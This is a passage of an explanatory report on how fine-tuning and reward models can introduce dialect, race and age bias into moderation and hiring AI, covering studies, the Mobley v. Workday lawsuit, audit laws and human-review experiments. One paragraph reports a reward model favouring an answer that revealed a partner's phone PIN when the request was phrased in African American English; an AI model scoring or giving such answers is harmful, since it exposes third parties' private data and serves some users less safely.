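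*SEAHateCheck* (2026) compares open models before and after LoRA fine-tuning on labelled hate speech in Southeast Asian languages. After fine-tuning, a larger share of the posts each model flagged were actually hateful, which indicates fewer false positives. But performance fell in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. A platform's average performance could therefore improve while its moderation became worse for some users, much as Taraghi and colleagues found with averages across groups.

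### Dialect in reward models

Annotators' judgments also shape a language model before any platform fine-tunes it for moderation. When developers use people's preferences between answers in post-training, they often train a separate "reward model" to predict those preferences and use it to score the language model's answers during training.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They then translated the texts with software from mainstream American English into African American English, which they call African American Language. A model was correct if it gave the preferred answer the higher score. All 17 were less accurate after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant for 12. One model gave the higher score to a refusal to reveal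 a partner's phone PIN when the request was in mainstream English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN when the request left out the word "is".

The models also gave lower scores to the translated answers than to the originals. The difference favoured mainstream English by a Cohen's d of 0.44 to 1.03, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. Cohen's d is the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Awkward translations may explain part of this gap, because the results for 2,365 pairs of texts written by people were mixed. On those pairs, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. However, the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no request attached, unlike the material reward models normally score.

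When a request was in African American English, all 17 models scored a mainstream English reply above one in that dialect. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The lower accuracy is more clearly a fault, since a user who asks the same question in another dialect should not get a less safe answer.

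*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar preference in six larger, post-trained language models. They tended to continue a text in standard English even when it began in African American English, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the preference most strongly. This fits the results for reward models but does not show that they caused the preference, which could also come from pretraining. Neither study tested whether a moderation classifier inherits the bias from its starting model.

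### Testing a system in the form in which it is used

Most of these tests give a model one text at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, a study from May 2026, found that this approach can underestimate dialect bias. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including rudeness and aggression, first separately and then in pairs.

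The models rated the African American English versions less favourably even when they rated each version separately, and the gaps generally grew in direct comparisons. For DeepSeek-V3, the number of traits with a Cohen's d above 0.5 rose from 8 to 11, and the average d rose by 52%. Naming the dialects in the prompt widened the gaps in comparisons further for two of the models. However, some other versions of Llama did not consistently show more bias in comparisons unless the prompt named the dialects.

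The researchers then used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated the versions separately, the average gap between them narrowed for half of the traits. When it compared them directly, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. The training had used scores for single tweets, so it did not train the model to treat the two dialects equally when comparing them.

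The study measured opinions about tweets, not decisions to remove them, but platforms also compare posts when deciding which reported ones moderators should see first. Suppose a model scores 50 matched pairs of harmless posts, and every score is below the threshold for removal. A test of single posts would find no wrongful removals in either dialect. But if the platform also uses the model to rank the posts in each pair by urgency, and the dialect B version ranks higher in 40 pairs, posts in dialect B will be placed ahead in the queue four times as often as their matches.

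A platform should therefore run its matched posts through the whole system, with the same prompt, threshold and ranking it uses on real posts. If the model normally sees a user's profile or location, the test should include those too, because they may reveal who speaks the dialect. A platform that uses one model both to remove posts and to rank reports needs to test each use separately, before and after fine-tuning.

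### Who decides what counts as an error

Every false-positive rate depends on someone's decision about which posts are harmless. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that if a benchmark's labels are biased, their audit could wrongly show a fault in the service, or miss a fault that the service shares with the labels.

Suppose some friends write 100 posts that use a reclaimed slur. The friends find 10 of the posts offensive, a majority of annotators find 60 offensive, and a written policy against most uses of the word forbids 80. Each larger set includes the smaller ones. A classifier removes exactly the 60 that the annotators found offensive.

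| Standard | Wrongly removed | Wrongly left up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 0 | 0 |
| Group concerned | 50 | 0 |
| Written policy | 0 | 20 |

Whether the classifier is perfect, far too strict or too lenient depends on the standard used to judge it. If it leaves up all of another group's harmless posts under every standard, the disparity between the groups is an error under the standard that makes the classifier too strict, but not under the one that makes it perfect.

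A majority of annotators is not a majority of users, and if the annotators share a misunderstanding, a majority vote only makes it look more certain. This weakens the argument that platforms should follow the majority because they serve everyone and no single group should decide what others have to read. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who do not speak African American English are over-represented among crowdworkers. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs. These annotators tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English.

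Members of the group concerned are better placed to know what a phrase means, but they may disagree, and it is not always clear which group that is. It might be speakers of African American English when a Black user writes the post, but it is the people attacked when the post is racist about Black people. People who sympathize with a group may also not know its dialect. Davidson and colleagues found that a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists flagged tweets in African American English as sexist almost twice as often as other tweets. They also point out that, even with a rule that a reclaimed slur is never offensive, it is unclear what to do when a white user directs it at a Black user.

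A written policy lets users know the rules in advance and gives them something to appeal to, but the results can differ greatly depending on who writes it. In Stranisci and colleagues' audit, Llama Guard 3, whose categories come from Meta's usage policy, agreed much less with the other two guard models than they did with each other. Among sentences that none of the simpler filters had caught, about 69% of Llama Guard 3's flags were for privacy or intellectual property, while 75% of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and how people are represented. Clear instructions also do not guarantee fair labels. The crowdworkers who labelled Sap and colleagues' first collection had been told to judge the whole tweet and its context instead of reacting to particular words, but the classifiers trained on those labels still had some of the widest gaps.

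The three standards can be combined, since a policy can define what is forbidden while speakers of a dialect decide whether a post in that dialect violates the policy. For example, a platform might forbid insults aimed at a person and ask speakers whether a phrase is an insult or a greeting. It should also keep each annotator's label, not just the majority label, so that auditors can calculate false-positive rates under more than one standard. If the gap in false-positive rates between dialects is 2 percentage points by the majority labels and 15 by the speakers' labels, fine-tuning on more majority labels is unlikely to close the 15-point gap.

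## Who answers for a discriminatory decision, and what human review adds

When a platform wrongly removes a user's post, the user can often do little more than appeal to the platform. Rejected job and loan applicants have stronger rights, because discrimination law has long covered hiring and credit. In a lawsuit, the main question is whether the decisions were discriminatory, regardless of which stage of training caused the discrimination.

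### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a diploma or a test score that excluded far more Black than white workers, and it had not shown that either predicted job performance.

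In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that a plaintiff claiming disparate impact must show a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. The plaintiff does not have to show intent. Under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the employer as well but that the employer refused to adopt. Employers have an easier defence against age claims, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

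This makes amplification over the starting model legally important. Suppose fine-tuning widens an employer's selection-rate gap from 6 points to 20, as it did for the invented lender, and the people selected do no better in the job than before. A rejected applicant from the disadvantaged group could argue that the starting model was the less discriminatory alternative. Amplification over the data matters less to liability, because an employer can be liable even if its model only copies its managers' bias, much as St George's was at fault for a program that imitated its selectors.

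Disparate treatment is harder to apply to a model. It requires a decision made because of a protected trait, but it doesn't require ill will. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer discriminated by charging women more for their pensions because women live longer on average, even though the average was accurate. A fine-tuned model that marks a résumé down for the word "women's" arguably does something similar, but nobody at the employer chose that rule, and the law is unsettled on whether a pattern the model learned counts as the employer's own decision. If an audit reveals the pattern and the employer keeps using the model, an applicant would have a stronger argument that the employer chose to discriminate.

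Since 1991, Title VII has also barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. So an employer that finds a gap between groups after fine-tuning cannot safely close it by lowering the threshold for one group. Correcting the training data, or choosing a different model for everyone, is easier to defend.

### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

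The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies. It comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, not from a statute, and courts do not have to follow it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi overstate the rule when they describe a selection-rate ratio below 80% as prima facie evidence of adverse impact that the employer must answer by showing that its selection method is job-related.

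The guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions. Suppose an employer selects 50% of 5,000 applicants from one group and 45% of 5,000 from another. The ratio is 0.90, which passes, but the difference is about five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation and a court could still find a disparate impact. If the employer selects two of four applicants from one group and one of four from the other, the ratio is 0.50, which fails, but with only eight applicants it is almost no evidence of a disparate impact.

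An employer should therefore not treat a ratio of 0.81 after fine-tuning as proof that its model is lawful. If the agencies rescind the guidelines, the ratio will lose its official role in enforcement, but Title VII will still prohibit unjustified disparate impact.

### The case against Workday

The best-known lawsuit over automated hiring is partly about whether the company that supplies the software can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Many employers use Workday's software to receive and screen applications. Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later, which he takes as a sign that software made the decision.

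He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the plaintiffs claim that the tools rely on biased training data, or that they mimic and exacerbate employers' past discrimination. In this report's terms, they allege both reproduction and amplification.

Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024 Judge Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Federal anti-discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and she reasoned that a company can become an agent when employers hand over a traditional task to it, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet maker would not qualify if an employer used its software to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, because the maker would have taken no part in the decision.

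At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

But she rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not plausibly alleged that it finds candidates for employers. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way.

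Workday also argued that its tools differ from one employer to the next, so there was no single practice to challenge. Lin found it plausible that the tools share a component that discriminates. This question would matter even more if a vendor fine-tuned a separate model on each customer's records, because the scientific dispute over whether bias comes from pretraining or fine-tuning data could then affect who can sue together. Applicants to different employers would have a common complaint if the bias came from the shared starting model, but they might have to sue separately if it came from each employer's records.

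In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she later included people whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored, ranked or screened. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but she left that argument for a later stage.

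On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's discrimination law, even though some plaintiffs live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state. HR Dive reports that she also kept a disability claim from a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that the tools screened her out using proxies such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and the theory that Workday was liable because it used the tools in its own hiring. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

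More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and not to let the plaintiffs represent potentially millions of other applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence the features ever scored most of the 15,000. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

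Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks because most job applications fail. If the features raised an older applicant's chance of rejection from 90% to 95%, people would still report mostly rejections from both sets of employers. A useful comparison would need the rates for older and younger applicants, and Workday says the data the two sides exchanged does not include age.

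### What is public about Workday's tools

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The company told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers control their own hiring, and that its technology uses only qualifications, not protected traits. A tool that leaves out protected traits can still rely on proxies for them, but that possibility isn't evidence that Workday's tools do so.

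The published court rulings and reports do not describe the training data or show whether Workday fine-tuned an existing model. The case therefore cannot be used as an example of fine-tuning amplifying bias, but its outcome will matter to companies that supply fine-tuned models.

Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the test data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, describes a May 2026 ruling in which a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects the test data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted it to a regulator. The judge also declined to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them.

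Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay confidential. The best evidence of what fine-tuning did is a test of the same applicants before and after it. If many companies follow this advice, such tests may exist but be hidden from applicants and researchers. A law requiring companies to publish audit results would make them harder to keep secret.

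### Weaker federal enforcement

Private lawsuits have become more important because the federal government has largely withdrawn from disparate-impact cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had supported Mobley (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In April 2025 the president issued an executive order directing agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the EEOC later moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

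An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue. But a rejected applicant sees only one decision, while an agency can demand an employer's records of thousands of decisions. With less enforcement, anyone is therefore less likely to discover a disparity that grew during fine-tuning.

The legal basis is less secure for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact. Lenders have had to consider it largely because of the regulation that implements the Act, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove it from that regulation. Mortgage lenders also have to comply with the Fair Housing Act, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that this law covers disparate impact. A lender should check the current regulation before deciding that an unintended gap between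 groups carries no legal risk.

### Rules that require a test

Discrimination law mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed. A few newer laws also require organisations to test or document their systems in advance, though they differ on whether a system must be tested again after fine-tuning.

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also leaves out age and disability, the two traits for which post-training made models less favourable to already disadvantaged applicants.

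The law requires a yearly audit, so an employer could commission one in January, fine-tune its model in February and argue that the audit remains valid until the next January. An applicant could reply that the fine-tuned model is a different tool, but the law does not expressly settle the point. In some circumstances an employer can also rely on an audit of other employers' data, which would reveal little about a model fine-tuned on the employer's own records.

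*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but fines deter only if somebody detects the violations. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies that the responsible city department had already reviewed, finding one problem.

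According to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. An employer that cannot blame the model has a good reason to test it after each round of fine-tuning, although the provision does not require an audit.

A 2024 Colorado law dealt more directly with changes to a model. As passed, it required organisations that use AI for important decisions, including hiring and lending, to assess the risk of discrimination every year and again within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". Fine-tuning on new records could well qualify. In 2025, legislators considered replacing the law and postponed its start to June 2026, so an organisation should check the current text before relying on this clause.

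The European Union's AI Act has the broadest scope. Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain that it classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their providers to manage risks, govern their data, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. The Act also classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It does not list content moderation, but the EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to reasons and to an appeal that is not decided by software alone. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

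Most of these duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted in 2024, an organisation can also become a provider by fine-tuning, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that turns a general chat model into a credit scorer would probably take on a provider's duties. An employer that fine-tunes a vendor's recruitment tool would take them on if the vendor had not planned for the change in its original assessment and the change affects the tool's compliance.

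The Act has a separate test for becoming the provider of a general-purpose model. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests that a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an adapter on a company's own records would take a tiny fraction of that. The company could therefore avoid the duties of a general-purpose model provider and still have those of a high-risk system provider.

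A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring and credit, providers generally do this assessment themselves, so it is less independent than New York's audit.

| Rule | Main requirement | New test after fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | No unjustified disparity in employment | None required, but the employer is liable for the results |
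| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent audit within the past year | No express requirement |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | No use of AI as a defence | Not under this provision |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | Yearly assessment by the organisation | Yes, within 90 days of a substantial change |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Assessment before use, usually by the provider | Yes, after a substantial modification |

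Even the last two rules leave the organisation to judge whether its fine-tuning was "substantial". It would have to test the model to find out, because even a small adapter that seems minor may have a large effect. Bakman and colleagues' animal-breeding examples showed how much a small dataset can change a model's answers about gender.

### Whether human reviewers correct a biased model

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes, and the law sometimes encourages them to. GeekWire notes that New York's law has exemptions for hiring systems that keep humans involved. Workday's defence also depends partly on recruiters making the decisions.

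Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested human review as a safeguard with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 rounds of résumé screening. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White men and two of them Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the study. Names and memberships in student or cultural associations indicated race.

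Participants first chose without any recommendation, and then with recommendations that they believed came from AI but that the researchers had set. In a neutral round, the recommendations included one White and one non-White candidate. In another round, they were moderately biased, at rates taken from tests of real language models. In the severe version, they included only White or only non-White candidates. Some participants saw recommendations that matched common stereotypes about race and high- or low-paid jobs, while others saw the reverse.

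Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendation or a neutral one. When the recommendations were biased, participants favoured whichever group the AI favoured. The University of Washington (2025), where most of the researchers work, reports that participants' choices closely matched moderate bias and followed severe bias, which should have been the easiest to notice, around 90% of the time.

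There were only two qualified candidates from each group, so any participant who picked three qualified people had to take both from one group and one from the other. If 90% of participants took both from the favoured group, each candidate in that group had a 95% chance of an interview, and each candidate in the other group had a 55% chance. The selection-rate ratio would be 0.58, far below the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. The ratio falls below that threshold whenever more than two-thirds of participants take both candidates from the same group. Even with a person making every decision, the disparity would be large enough to attract a regulator's attention.

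Some participants took an implicit association test before screening, which reduced the effect. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high or low status. Taking it first increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. Wilson and colleagues measured the chance of selecting those candidates, which is different from the 13% drop in bias that the university describes. The improvement is small compared with the effect of the recommendations.

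Participants' opinions of the AI mattered too, but those who considered its recommendations poor or unimportant could still be influenced by them. Previous experience of hiring or using AI made no clear difference, nor did participants' own beliefs about race and status. This weakens the argument that experienced recruiters would resist the AI's influence, though it comes from an exploratory analysis of online participants.

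People would probably follow the AI less often in some real decisions than they did in the experiment. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI did not mean choosing a worse candidate, and participants would never have to work with the people they chose. A recruiter might reject a recommendation to interview someone obviously weaker. The study also included only male candidates. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies conflict on whether people reduce or amplify a model's bias.

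Even a careful reviewer would find it hard to notice a change caused by fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning cuts a model's selection rate for one group from 54% to 42%. A recruiter who sees the results for 25 applicants from that group would typically see about 10 or 11 recommended instead of 13 or 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The recruiter may not see the rejected applicants at all, because many systems pass on only a shortlist. Someone has to add up the decisions across all recruiters to see the pattern.

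The experiment does suggest a better way to use human reviewers. Participants were even-handed when they chose without a recommendation, so an employer could ask recruiters to judge a random sample of applications, including ones the model rejected, before they see its scores. The employer could then compare their choices with the model's for each group to see where they differ. Making this comparison on the same applications before and after fine-tuning would also show whether the model's choices had moved further from the recruiters'. Recruiters have biases of their own, so agreement with them would not prove that the model was fair.
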